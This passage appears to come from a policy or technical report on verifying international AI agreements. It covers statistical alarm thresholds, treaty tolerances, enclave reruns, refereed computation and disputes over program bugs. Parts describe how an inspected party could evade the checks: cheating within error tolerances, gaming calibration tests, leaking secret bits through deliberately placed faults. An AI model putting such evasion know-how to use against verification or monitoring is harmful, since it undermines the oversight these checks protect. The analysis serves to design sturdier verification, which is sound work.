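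**Sequential tests.** State B can also keep a running score, so it doesn't have to fix the period in advance. The score starts at 1, and State B raises an alarm if it reaches 1,000. A fail is 11 times as likely if State A is cheating on one record in 1,000 as if it is honest, so each fail multiplies the score by 11. Each pass multiplies it by about 0.999. If State A is honest, the chance that the score ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long State B watches. The month with four fails would take the score from 1 to about 730, just short of an alarm. A clean month would then bring it down to about 36, while a month with one fail would leave it near 400. The test that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built for stolen weights relies on a similar principle.

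A long honest period drives the score far below 1, so a state that starts to cheat after behaving for a year takes longer to catch. State B can prevent this by never letting the score fall below 1, but it then loses the lifetime guarantee and has to accept an occasional false alarm.

An agreement can send a random share of fails to a more revealing examination even when the total is within the tolerance. If one fail in four is sent, a state that cheats on one record in 10,000 has a 59% chance each year of having at least one real violation examined. Hiding its violations among the normal errors doesn't protect it there, because the examination looks for the cause of each fail instead of counting fails. If the examination can find the cause, it would also bring the scheme closer to Aumann and Lindell's requirement of accusing only the guilty. An honest State A would face about one such examination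 a year.

Random deeper checks seem to be the strongest of these replies, because the other two catch a small, steady cheat only slowly, and slow detection may be useless. Researchers who study inspection games, which model an inspector and a party that may break the rules on purpose, call the deadline for detection the critical time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines it as the longest an inspector can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to achieve its aim. Daley (2026) makes the same point about training in *Proving the Negative*, an article on what arms control teaches about limits on AI. A check that finds a forbidden training run only after the model is finished and copied still provides information, but too late to serve as a warning.

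### Who sets the targets?

Inspection games start from ordinary statistics (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995, *Inspection Games*). A laboratory testing a drug also has to balance false alarms against missed effects, but an inspected state, unlike a drug, studies the test and adjusts. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) therefore treats the best inspection scheme as one that makes the other side choose to comply, which may differ from the one that catches the most violations. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2011) applies the same approach to dividing a limited inspection budget among several states. An AI agreement covering many data centres would have to divide its samples in a similar way.

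These models need numbers that somebody has to choose. Nuclear material accounting, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear material has not gone missing, has had such targets for decades. According to Bonin, Uribe and colleagues (2020), in *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment*, the IAEA works with four quantities:

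- how much missing material matters, based on the minimum needed for a nuclear explosive
- how quickly inspectors must notice, based on the time needed to turn the material into a usable weapon part
- the probability of detecting a diversion
- the probability of a false alarm

Experts disagree about the right values, but Bonin and colleagues argue that the quantities at least give them common terms for the debate. The rest of nuclear arms control mostly lacks such measures. For the three-fail rule, the equivalent values would be 0.1% of records, one month, 64% and 0.4%. The first two are harder to set for AI than for plutonium, because there is no accepted figure for how much forbidden computing is dangerous or how quickly it becomes dangerous.

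Test-ban negotiators faced the same choice in 1963. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so some events would remain suspicious unless inspectors went to look. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley writes that neither figure came from a seismologist, and that each reflected how much remaining doubt a government would accept. The two sides also disagreed over inspection procedures and treaty language. The talks for a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year banned tests everywhere except underground, where verification was hardest.

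An inspection quota limits how many alarms one side may follow up, so it is the counterpart of a tolerance. If the 1963 figures of three and seven were applied to the invented data centre, an honest State A would have more than three wrong fails in 48% of years, but more than seven in only 3%. With a quota of three, State B would often have fails it could not examine, and a cheat could hope that its violation was among them.

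Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, also warns that opponents of an agreement can exploit real technical doubt. During the test-ban debates, they pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and secrecy. Opponents picked the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject a ban. Someone who wanted to block an AI agreement could do the same by insisting on a tolerance of zero.

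### The Threshold Test Ban: a written tolerance

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, by the Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2007), the delegations left the limit blank in the draft treaty for Nixon and Brezhnev to settle in person at their summit.

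The limit needed a tolerance from the start, because weapon designers could not predict exactly how large an explosion would be. A test planned just below 150 kilotons might exceed that. A presidential directive of June 1974 allowed American negotiators to accept up to two slight, unintended breaches a year. That October, the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Stoessel, reached an oral understanding with the Soviets about what "slight" and "unintended" meant.

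Officials in Washington then lost track of the understanding. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Iklé told the president's national security adviser that he had learned of it only two months before. To his knowledge, it had never reached the Verification Panel, the government committee on such questions. Stoessel later received instructions, since published by the State Department, to go over the points with the Soviets again and confirm them, because the administration planned to describe them to the Senate.

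The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the final wording, under which one or two slight, unintended breaches a year "would not be considered a violation of the Treaty". Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either side could request consultations. The United States also told the Soviet Union that it would review every breach to make sure that none was part of a general attempt to exceed the limit. The full understanding went to the Senate with the treaty on 29 July 1976, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

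Several features of this text would suit an AI agreement. A breach within the tolerance didn't count as a violation, but the other side could still ask about it and watch for a pattern, which is one way to deal with a cheat that stays inside the allowance. The allowance of two would not transfer, because an honest State A, with 3.6 wrong fails a year on average, would exceed it in about 70% of years. "Slight" would not transfer directly either, because a one-bit fail, unlike an explosion, has no size. The enclave would have to report how far a record missed the standard, which means releasing more than one bit.

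The understanding also covered only one source of error, the testing side's difficulty in predicting its own explosions. It made no allowance for the other side's difficulty in measuring them. These errors need different allowances. If State A accidentally loads the wrong model, it has committed a real but innocent breach. If the program wrongly fails a correct record, no breach has happened, and the fail should not count against State A's allowance for innocent breaches.

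The measuring problem caused the quarrel of the 1980s, when the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. O'Neill lists this among six charges of treaty violation where the dispute was mainly about facts rather than the meaning of the text. American experts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded far away. The conversion from wave strength to kilotons depends on the rock the waves pass through. The rock beneath the American test site in Nevada weakens the waves more than the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan does, so a conversion based on Nevada makes Soviet explosions look too large.

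This was a common-mode error. If the conversion was too high, it was too high for every Soviet test at that site, so later apparent breaches added little evidence to the first. More seismic data of the same kind could not settle the matter, because every new estimate used the same disputed conversion.

Meanwhile, the treaty remained unratified. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, set out the critics' case in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, arguing that judgements about Soviet violations rested on interpreting signals received thousands of miles away. The administration refused to ratify the treaty unless Moscow accepted better verification, and Moscow rejected further negotiation. The United States nevertheless kept to the 150-kiloton limit.

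The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 broke the deadlock. Each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site with its own instruments close to the blast. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), the experiments let nuclear experts from both sides assess methods for measuring yield before ratification. Both governments could also check the seismic estimates made from a distance against explosions of known size. In January 1991, Weissenberger described the treaty as recently ratified.

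### Calibrating a pass-or-fail check

Two states could do something similar with an AI check before its verdicts count. They would jointly prepare harmless records, some compliant and some with deliberate violations, and run them through the agreed program on the data centre's machines. Both sides would know the right answers, so they could spot each wrong verdict without revealing any secrets.

Measuring a rare error takes many records. If 100,000 compliant test records, nearly three years' worth of State A's monthly samples, gave ten wrong fails, the true rate would probably lie between about 0.5 and 1.8 in 10,000. That range still leaves room for the small cheat described above. Planted violations would measure the detection rate in the same way. Any major change of chips or software would require another round of testing, as a different test site would have in the 1980s.

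Calibration is also less reliable here than in the nuclear case, because State A's error rate can depend on whether it knows it is being tested, whereas an explosion's size does not depend on who is watching. If State A ran its test records under tidier conditions than its real work, its real error rate would be higher than the measured one, and an honest State A would get extra fails. A dishonest State A could instead run the tests carelessly to obtain a high official error rate, and so a generous tolerance, and then cheat on its real work while keeping its total fails within that tolerance. State B could counter this by mixing test records into ordinary traffic at random times, which would require State A to run them without knowing which they were.

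Daley recommends that such tests use threat models agreed in advance, disclosed funding, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. This would make it harder for either side to invent a new engineering objection whenever an agreement came close. He cites the precedent of the Group of Scientific Experts, which Bonin and colleagues date to 1976. It spent two decades testing the methods that later became the monitoring system for the comprehensive test ban. Daley thinks an AI version would have to work in much shorter cycles, and suggests starting with national or unofficial exercises before governments commit to a treaty position.

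## Can the check be repeated or narrowed without leaking the secret?

State B has four failed checks and no explanation. Its easiest response is to have the enclave rerun the agreed program on the same four records, which the commitments keep fixed. If a temporary fault in the enclave caused the failures, the second run should pass.

### What a second run can settle

Cankaya's design already repeats each check, because the enclave's three computers must agree on every verdict. A random fault in one of them leads to no verdict rather than a false fail. Suppose random faults make each computer misjudge one record in 1,000, a deliberately high figure. All three would make the same mistake on about one record in a billion. They would disagree on about three in 1,000, so about nine of the month's 3,000 records would end without a verdict.

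A majority vote among three computers would settle those nine. The vote would go wrong only if two computers misjudged the same record, which at this fault rate happens for about three records in a million, or once in nine years at State A's data centre.

Adding computers doesn't reduce errors that they all share. If the agreed program wrongly fails one honest record in 10,000, it will produce 0.3 false fails a month whether it runs on three computers or thirty. Extra computers also don't help with a badly coded rule, a wrong log entry, or a fault in the original computation, which the record preserves. State B learns something new from a second run only if something relevant has changed, such as the hardware or the software.

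*EigenAI* (2026) describes a commercial system that settles disputes by committee vote. When a customer disputes an AI's answer, each committee member reruns the computation in its own enclave and votes on whether the result is byte-for-byte identical. If at least two-thirds of the votes confirm the answer, it stands. Otherwise the company that produced it pays a penalty, and the committee's majority answer replaces it. The reruns happen only in a dispute, so they add no overhead to ordinary use.

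Two rival states can't assemble a large committee of independent voters. If each state supplies one computer and a third party supplies another, the third party decides every split vote, so a state that secretly controlled the third machine could produce any verdict it liked. Requiring a unanimous vote prevents that but lets either state block a verdict.

The two states could also repeat the check somewhere else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes rerunning declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and that would ideally report only whether the declaration was correct. The records would have to be sent there, and the paper warns that in some futures they would be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Cankaya does not let the records leave the inspected party's facility, even encrypted, so a third party's computer has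 to be brought there.

Repeats need firmer rules when an AI classifier makes the judgement, because its answer can change from run to run. Suppose a classifier fails a forbidden record 80% of the time and an honest one 5% of the time. If State A may ask for four more runs and count any pass as final, a forbidden record gets through 67% of the time. If State B may ask for four more and count any fail as final, an honest record fails 23% of the time. Taking the majority of five runs, with the number fixed in advance, lets 6% of forbidden records through and fails 0.1% of honest ones. These figures hold only if the runs err independently, and a classifier that misreads a text because of its unusual wording may misread it all five times.

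### How much repeated verdicts give away

Rerunning the same program on the same records gives State B almost no new information, because it could have predicted the answer. Information starts to leak when the question changes between runs.

Suppose the agreement limits how much computing State A may use for a training run, and the exact amount is secret. The program passes any run below the limit. If State B could repeat the check with any limit it chose, it could start in the middle of the possible range. A pass would rule out the upper half and a fail the lower half, and the next limit would split what was left. Each verdict reveals at most one bit, but 20 verdicts can distinguish 2^20 possibilities, or about a million, so State B would know the secret amount to within about a millionth of the range.

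The 3,000 routine verdicts each month reveal little, because a nearly certain answer carries little information. With one false fail in 10,000, an honest month's verdicts reveal about 4.4 bits in total. They could reveal 3,000 bits only if each record were equally likely to pass or fail, and State B can't arrange that as long as the program is fixed and the sample is random. But after a fail, State B will want to choose the next records and adjust the program, and both would let it learn more from each verdict.

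Twenty bits are a tiny fraction of a model's weights, which run to trillions of bits, but they can be enough to reveal all of a short secret, such as the size of a training run. Cankaya thinks it realistic to hold hidden signals among the AI servers below some thousands of bits per second. He is stricter about the enclave, where the inspecting party's own machines handle weights and customer data, and writes that even a single-digit number of bits leaked there could matter.

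An agreement can limit how much repeated checks leak. Before the first verdict, it can fix the program, its thresholds and the records to be repeated, so that State B cannot use earlier answers to choose later questions. It can also cap the number of repeats, preferably over the life of the agreement, because bits from separate disputes add up. Repeating the check inside the enclave before releasing anything leaks the least. If the program reruns every failing record five times and releases only the majority result, State B gets the benefit of five runs but receives only one bit.

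### A missing result is also a signal

Withholding a doubtful result doesn't stop the leak. Yen and Joye's *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis* (2000) describes an attack that recovers bits of a secret key only from whether a device still answers correctly after a temporary fault. State B could do something similar in the enclave by making its own computer disagree on purpose. Cankaya counts one leaked bit per deliberate fault, and the agreed limit on faults, or fault budget, is meant to contain this leakage.

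One bit per fault seems too low an estimate of the leak if the saboteur can choose where the fault falls. The model weights are an input to every check, so State B's computer could read a number between 1 and 3,000 from them and disagree only on the record in that position. State B would see which record had no verdict and learn about 11.6 bits. A budget of three faults a month allows about 4.5 billion placements, or about 32 bits a month and 385 a year. State B could therefore learn more bits in a year than a 256-bit encryption key contains, without exceeding its budget.

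The enclave can stop a saboteur from leaking information through the choice of which records fail by publishing only the monthly number of missing verdicts. If that number ranges from zero to three, it reveals at most two bits a month. The enclave would rerun the affected records without naming them. It would also have to release all results at a fixed time, because a delay would show where a rerun had happened. Cankaya's design already includes a device that can send results in batches or at random times for this reason.

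The size of the budget depends on how often honest machines fail. If accidental faults averaged 0.3 a month, an honest pair of states would exceed a budget of three in about 0.03% of months. The budget alone does not show whose machine is responsible, so the enclave could also count how often each computer disagrees with the other two. Accidents should be spread evenly over three equally reliable machines, so the probability that one of them would dissent in at least nine of ten disagreements by chance is about 1 in 1,000. Publishing the counts once a year would reveal very little. Examining the suspect machine is harder, because it has handled State A's secrets and State B cannot take it home.

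Cankaya leaves open how much leakage from technical failures and retries would be acceptable, if any.

### A warhead test that hides only a match

Nuclear researchers have studied a check whose leakage depends on the result. In a 2014 *Nature* paper, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to compare warheads that borrowed from zero-knowledge proofs. A panel from Sandia and Los Alamos, two American weapons laboratories, examined the proposal that September and published its conclusions in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015).

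The test sends fast neutrons through an object and records how many arrive at each point of a detector, producing an image like an X-ray. That image would reveal the warhead's design, so the host (the inspected party) preloads the detector with the image's negative. Suppose both sides agree on a target of 1,000 counts at every point. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one point, the host preloads 700 there. After the measurement, a genuine warhead gives about 1,000 everywhere, apart from random variation of about 32 (the square root of 1,000). The inspector sees a flat image with no design information.

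A dishonest host could preload one detector to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host presents several objects and several preloaded detectors, and the inspector decides at the last minute which detector to use with which object. With one genuine object, one fake and a detector matched to each, the inspector picks a wrong pairing half the time, which produces an image that is not flat. After N successful comparisons, the inspector's confidence that the objects are identical is 1 − 0.5^N, so reaching 95% takes five comparisons and reaching 99% takes seven.

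The secret is protected only if the test succeeds. An object that lets through 450 neutrons at our point gives 1,150 counts instead of 1,000, so the inspector learns that it lets through 150 more than the reference there. If the neutron source never switches on, the detector still shows the preloaded 700, and subtracting that from 1,000 gives the warhead's secret value of 300. The same subtraction works at every other point. A genuine warhead placed slightly out of line reveals its internal edges, because the image has too many counts on one side of each edge and too few on the other. Marleau and colleagues write that showing an inspector a result should count as handing it over.

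Even if every measurement passes, repeating them can leak secrets through smaller errors. If a misalignment adds 20 counts at one point, the random variation of 32 hides it in a single measurement. Averaging 23 measurements reduces the variation to about 6.6, so the excess stands out.

Repetition is also slow. Each measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours, and the panel doubted that anyone would make many more than a few tens per object. In a cryptographic proof, one wrong answer exposes a cheat, but a physical test sometimes fails by accident. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a shorter paper by Marleau, Brubaker and others from much the same panel, describes a trade-off between confidence and leakage. The host may even want an occasional fail. The panel recalled that Saddam Hussein said he wanted his neighbours to believe he had nuclear weapons.

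The panel suggested separating the counts from their positions, as if the detector's pixels were mixed in a box before anyone counted them. A wrong count in one pixel would still show a mismatch, but not its location. It was unclear whether the spread of the counts would itself reveal something. The host could also check the neutron dose before showing the result, but a host allowed to withhold results could hide the damaging ones, which would make the inspector's last-minute choice less effective.

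Inspectors will want proof that the equipment rejects a fake, so it must be possible to produce a mismatch on demand. In the warhead test, that demonstration would expose part of the preloaded image. The AI check is easier to demonstrate safely because its fail result is as short as its pass result, and the states can use harmless planted records. The warhead test also shows only that objects match a reference, so unless inspectors already accept one warhead as genuine, every object could be an identical empty container. Likewise, repeating an AI check doesn't help if its rule is wrong.

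### Narrowing a disagreement to one operation

When the enclave's computers disagree, the states have a better option than running everything again. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) gives a method for a customer with a weak computer who has hired several powerful ones for the same job and received different answers. The method finds the right answer as long as at least one of the powerful computers is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest.

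A computation is a chain of steps, so if two computers start from the same data and finish with different results, they must have agreed before some step and disagreed after it. To find that step, a referee asks each computer for a hash of its entire state, meaning everything in its memory, at chosen points.

In an eight-step job, for example, the referee first compares the two computers' hashes after step 4. They match, so the computers diverged later. The hashes differ after step 6 but match after step 5, so the computers diverged at step 6. They agree on that step's input but not its output, so the referee runs the step itself to see which computer was wrong.

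Each comparison halves the disputed stretch, so a job of about a million steps takes 20 rounds and one of a billion takes 30. Neither computer can change its account along the way, because each hash commits it to a state. The researchers built a prototype called Quin for ordinary Windows programs and tried it on commercial cloud servers. They published a fuller description in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013).

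In the enclave, this would settle a two-to-one split without giving the third party the deciding vote. Each state trusts its own machine, so each believes that at least one honest machine is in the contest. If the outvoted computer is right, the referee will find that out. If State B's computer made a deliberate error to signal a secret bit, the referee would identify that computer as the one at fault, and this would count against State B.

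### Verde and the cost of refereeing AI models

The halving method suits ordinary programs better than AI models, whose state fills many gigabytes. In tests reported in *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), hashing the weights and training data structures of a model with eight billion parameters took about 15 seconds. Doing that after every training step would add a great deal of computing time, so *Verde* searches in two stages.

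In the first stage, each computer saves its state only occasionally during training, for example at 100 points. When a dispute arises, both send the hashes of their 100 saved states at once, and the referee finds the interval where the hashes first differ. The computers rerun only that interval, saving 100 finer points, and the process repeats until one training step is left. With 100 points per round, a run of a million steps takes three rounds instead of 20. Rerunning adds about 1% to the original work, and the saved states take up a few terabytes for the eight-billion-parameter model. With 20 points, the storage falls to a few hundred gigabytes, but the extra work rises to between 5% and 6%.

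The second stage looks inside the disputed step. A training step consists of a fixed sequence of operations, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. For each operation, both computers hash the inputs, the outputs and a description of the operation. The referee finds the first entry that differs and then does one of three things:

- If the computers describe different operations, it checks which description fits the agreed model.
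- If they claim different inputs, it asks them to prove where the inputs came from. Only the honest computer can trace them to the agreed starting point or to an earlier operation.
- If they agree on the inputs but claim different outputs, it recomputes that operation.

The referee has to do substantial computation only in the last case, and it takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Arun and colleagues note that if an operation is still too large, the computers can split it further and continue the search.

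Everything depends on two honest computers getting identical results. If they round differently, the search will still end at a single operation, where both are right by their own arithmetic, and the referee will blame one of them for nothing. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a software library, RepOps, which forces every chip to add numbers in the same order. The chips then cannot share out the work as efficiently as usual. In *Verde*'s measurements, the extra time compared with standard software was:

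| Model | Chip | Ordinary use | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100 (40 GB) | 84% | 312% |
| Llama (1 billion) | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama (1 billion) | A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama (8 billion) | A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

(For large matrix multiplications alone, the paper's introduction gives an overhead below 30%, while its own benchmarks show about 35% on one chip and 60 to 70% on another.)

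Running everything twice at these speeds still takes less than ten times the computation of the original job. Arun and colleagues estimate that cryptographic proofs take 10,000 times or more. But State A would have to use the slower software for all its work, since nobody knows in advance which records will be disputed. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. His alternative is to imitate the original chips' rounding inside the enclave, which doesn't slow the data centre and gives the referee the exact arithmetic it needs.

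RepOps also ran only on one chip at a time, on NVIDIA hardware and in 32-bit arithmetic, while large models in data centres use many chips at once and usually lower precision. Arun and colleagues leave computation across several chips to future work.

### What the referee gets to see

*Verde* was designed for correctness rather than secrecy, and its referee knows the model, the starting weights and the training data, which State A would never give to State B. Even a referee that saw only the last disputed operation could receive dozens of megabytes of weights and intermediate values, whereas a verdict is a single bit.

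Splitting the operation further reduces how much the referee sees. The smallest step is one multiplication and one addition involving three numbers, or 96 bits in 32-bit arithmetic. Narrowing the dispute from ten million such steps to one takes about 24 more halvings. But State B's computer could choose where to go wrong, and therefore which 96 bits the referee sees. If the referee passed them on, State B could collect the weights piece by piece, though it would lose every dispute.

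The hashes protect large blocks of data, because nobody can guess a gigabyte of weights. But a 32-bit number has only about four billion possible values, so a computer can hash them all and find the one that matches. Near the end of the search, when the blocks are small, the computers would have to mix a shared secret random number into each hash or keep the whole exchange inside the enclave.

It seems safest to put the referee in the enclave too and let it release only the name of the computer that erred. Both states would then have to trust the referee, which Cankaya's design otherwise avoids. This is a modest demand, because the referee only has to compare hashes and do one multiplication and addition.

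Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for a referee, and they may suit a dispute over four records better than routine checks of 3,000. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. Four such proofs would take under an hour. But leading models are much larger, and these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so they don't reproduce the original rounding. Most also require the model's architecture to be public, and State A may regard the architecture as a secret. Such a proof could show that the approved model produces nearly these numbers, but it couldn't settle a dispute about the last digits.

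### The repeat in the running example

State A and State B agree to repeat the check once on the same four records, with the program, thresholds and log entries unchanged. To make the repeat more informative than the first run, they replace all three enclave computers with spares from other suppliers. The replaced machines stay under guard because they have processed State A's weights.

All four records fail again, on all three computers, including State A's own.

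State B can now rule out a passing fault in the enclave, although the unanimous first verdict had already made that unlikely. An accidental fault in the original computation would also make the repeated check fail, but it would have had to affect four separate records in one month. Refereeing and voting can't help, because both need computers that disagree. The result also doesn't test State A's explanation that the program mishandles an unusual batch size, since all three machines ran that program and would have made the same mistake.

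## What if the inspected party says the program is wrong?

State A blames the agreed program for the four fails, but State B can check only part of that claim. State B can read every line of the code, which both states approved, but not the four records that supposedly triggered the bug. In Cankaya's design, a small, simple device can check that the code carries both states' signatures before anyone uses it. Only State A has both the code and the records, so only it can trace how the program processes a failing record. If State A points to a faulty line, State B can confirm the fault, but not that the program ran that line on any of the four records.

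### Proving a bug with harmless records

State A can prove that a bug exists by making an artificial record that obeys the rules, contains nothing confidential and still fails. Suppose the four records came from batches of 37 requests. State A takes a model with public weights, invents some prompts, and runs them in batches of 37 on the same type of chip with the same software. State B's engineers repeat the run on their own chips, so they know the record is accurate. Both states then run the agreed program on this record and on a control record made the same way from batches of 32.

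If the batches of 37 fail and the batches of 32 pass, the bug is real, and State B doesn't have to trust State A's claim. Cheating alone would not produce this result. If State A had secretly used an unapproved model, the checks would fail because that model differs from the declared one, and an honest record has no such mismatch.

Even a real bug may not have caused the four fails. Large programs usually contain several bugs, and a cheating State A would have a strong reason to look for one. It could discover that batches of 37 fail and then claim that its four forbidden records came from such batches. The agreement can make this harder by requiring State A to commit to its batch sizes when it does the work, before State B draws a sample.

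Repairing the program and rerunning the four original records is a better test. If the rerun is exact, an honest record will now match to the last bit, but text from an unapproved model will almost certainly still differ, whatever batch size State A declared. A careless repair might simply pass every batch of 37, so the states should also make some records with the wrong model at that batch size and confirm that the repaired program fails them.

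If the artificial records pass, that is evidence against State A, and its strength depends on how easily State A could have reproduced a real bug. The earlier estimate, which allowed for common-mode errors, was a 29% chance of cheating, or about 4,200 months out of 14,460. In 10,000 of the 14,460 months, a common-mode error had caused the fails. Suppose harmless records could reproduce 90% of such errors. The pass would then rule out 9,000 of those 10,000 months, and the chance of cheating would rise to 4,200 out of 5,460, or 77%. If harmless records could reproduce only half of the errors, the chance would rise to 44%.

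An honest state can fail this test because the bug depends on something secret, such as an unusual feature of its model. It can try to strip out the secrets with a method programmers call test-case reduction. State A starts with a failing record and its copy of the agreed program. It replaces the customer's text with random words, reruns the work on real chips, and checks the result. If the record still fails, the text didn't trigger the bug and can stay out. State A then replaces half of the weights with random numbers, and keeps making replacements until any further change makes the failure disappear. What remains may be harmless enough to hand over, though it will still reveal something, such as how State A fills its chips.

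State B can search too, since it needs no secrets to run a public model at every batch size from 1 to 512. This also makes it harder for State A to stall by saying it is still looking.

In the running example, the artificial records pass at every batch size the two states try. State A now says the fault must depend on the design of its approved model, which it refuses to reveal.

### What "wrong" can mean

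The inspected party may be claiming that the code departs from its specification (the written description of what it should do), that the specification departs from the treaty rule, or that the enclave ran an unapproved program. Each problem needs a different remedy. All three came up in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), in which twenty people charged with drunk driving challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing machine. Its manufacturer, Draeger, joined the case late, and the court then gave the defendants a chance to have experts examine the source code.

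**The code departs from the specification.** The Alcotest takes a third breath sample only when the first two disagree too much. The experts' review confirmed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The error could make the final figure wrong whenever there was a third sample. No one had intended this behavior, so the court did not have to interpret any rule.

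The usual remedy is a test suite, a set of inputs with known correct answers that both sides run after every change. Whenever a bug is proven, they add an artificial record to the suite. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, whereas a formal proof shows that the code meets its specification for every possible input. Such proofs are practical only for small programs. Cankaya expects them for devices that compare bits or read file headers, and cites a hardware guard described in 3,543 lines of code as small enough. Replaying a large AI model takes far more code, and an AI classifier has no exact specification to prove it against. Two states could prove the output-comparison code correct, but would have to test the rest of the program.

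**The specification departs from the rule.** The Alcotest required 1.5 litres of breath. Some women over sixty cannot blow that much, and the police could have charged them with refusing the test. The machine was working as designed, so testing it against its specification would not have revealed the problem. The court lowered the minimum to 1.2 litres for women over sixty. It also ordered a tighter limit on how much a driver's readings could differ, partly because it thought this matched the legislature's intent.

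Two rival states have no court above them to decide whether the rule covers the compressed model described earlier, so they would have to decide themselves and then rewrite the specification. They can avoid some of these disputes by attaching worked examples to the agreement, each describing a case and stating whether it should pass.

**The wrong program ran.** The court ordered New Jersey to have the Alcotest's software locked so only the manufacturer could change it, to print the version number on every report, and to announce any revision. The version number is weak evidence because altered software could print the old one.

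Comparing hashes, or fingerprints, of the code is a stronger check. A compiler translates source code into the instructions that a machine runs. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source in the same way gets exactly the same instructions. Each state can therefore compile the agreed source at home and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the program in the enclave. The hash reveals nothing about the records, so this kind of complaint is the easiest to settle. The weakness is that both states must use the same compiler to get identical results, so a backdoor in it would affect both copies.

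Brookhaven's CIVET, the early warhead-measuring system, used a related method. It ran open code on a simple microprocessor, and the design called for both parties to hold keys for checking the software during operation, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

### Would separate versions help?

In the running example, all three enclave computers ran the same code. An agreement could instead have three teams each write their own version of the program from the same specification. A batch-size bug in one version would then make the computers disagree, which points to a fault in the program. In shared code, the same bug looks like a violation. Cankaya also asks that the machines not share too much code.

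John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested how independently such programs fail in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on only about 700 inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

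Some inputs are hard enough that different programmers get them wrong. Even so, those results imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have been wrong on about 37 inputs in a million, 19 times fewer than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have been wrong on about one.

A fail from all three separate versions would be stronger evidence against State A, but not proof, because an unusual batch size is the kind of input that several teams might overlook.

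### Who may test the program?

Each side will distrust the other's testers. Nuclear specialists use "authentication" for the inspecting party's process of confirming that the equipment is genuine and gives accurate results, and "certification" for the inspected party's process of confirming that it is safe and won't leak secrets. The two can conflict, because an inspecting party that takes a device away to examine it could also alter it.

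Britain and the United States faced this problem in 2010 and 2011, when they rehearsed the monitored dismantlement of a warhead. Britain played Avalonia, the host, whose warhead was to be dismantled, and the United States played Tachonia, the monitor (Hauck and Russell 2016, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* recounts that the teams soon argued over authentication. The monitors did not expect to justify their tests or their equipment preferences. The hosts expected an equal say in the tests and the choice of equipment, since a badly handled test could wrongly leave the treaty unverified. The monitors found the hosts' questions intrusive and refused to answer them, and the hosts began to doubt the monitors' sincerity.

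The hosts' worry applies to State A, which would suffer the consequences if State B botched a test of the agreed program. Britain and the United States were allies with an agreement that let them share classified nuclear information. Rivals would probably do worse unless they settled in advance who may run which tests and who must explain what.

A second workshop on authentication, in 2014, increased the two countries' support for developing equipment jointly. They have since worked on a radiation monitor designed from the start so that the host can certify it and the monitoring party can authenticate it. Developing the agreed program jointly would likewise give both sides a reason to trust it, but both could still miss the same mistake.

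The 2011 exercise also exposed a weakness in TRADS, a pass-or-fail Sandia instrument that reports only whether an item is consistent with its declared attributes, one of which is a minimum mass of plutonium. Its mass estimate depends heavily on assumptions about the object being measured. The two countries investigated by measuring the mock-up warhead again in 2013, and in 2014 they arranged its nuclear material in several different shapes. They varied a known object to find out where the method goes wrong, as State A would do with an artificial record.

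### Disputes in which the code was secret

In criminal courts, the secret part has usually been the code, so the defence could see the result but not how the program had reached it. *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett*, decided by the New Jersey Appellate Division in 2021, concerned a murder prosecution. Conventional analysis could not interpret traces of DNA from two guns and part of a ski mask, so the state used TrueAllele, a commercial program that estimates how likely a given person is to have contributed to a mixed sample. It linked Pickett to a revolver and the mask. His lawyers asked for the source code, but the company that makes TrueAllele, Cybergenetics, said the code was a trade secret.

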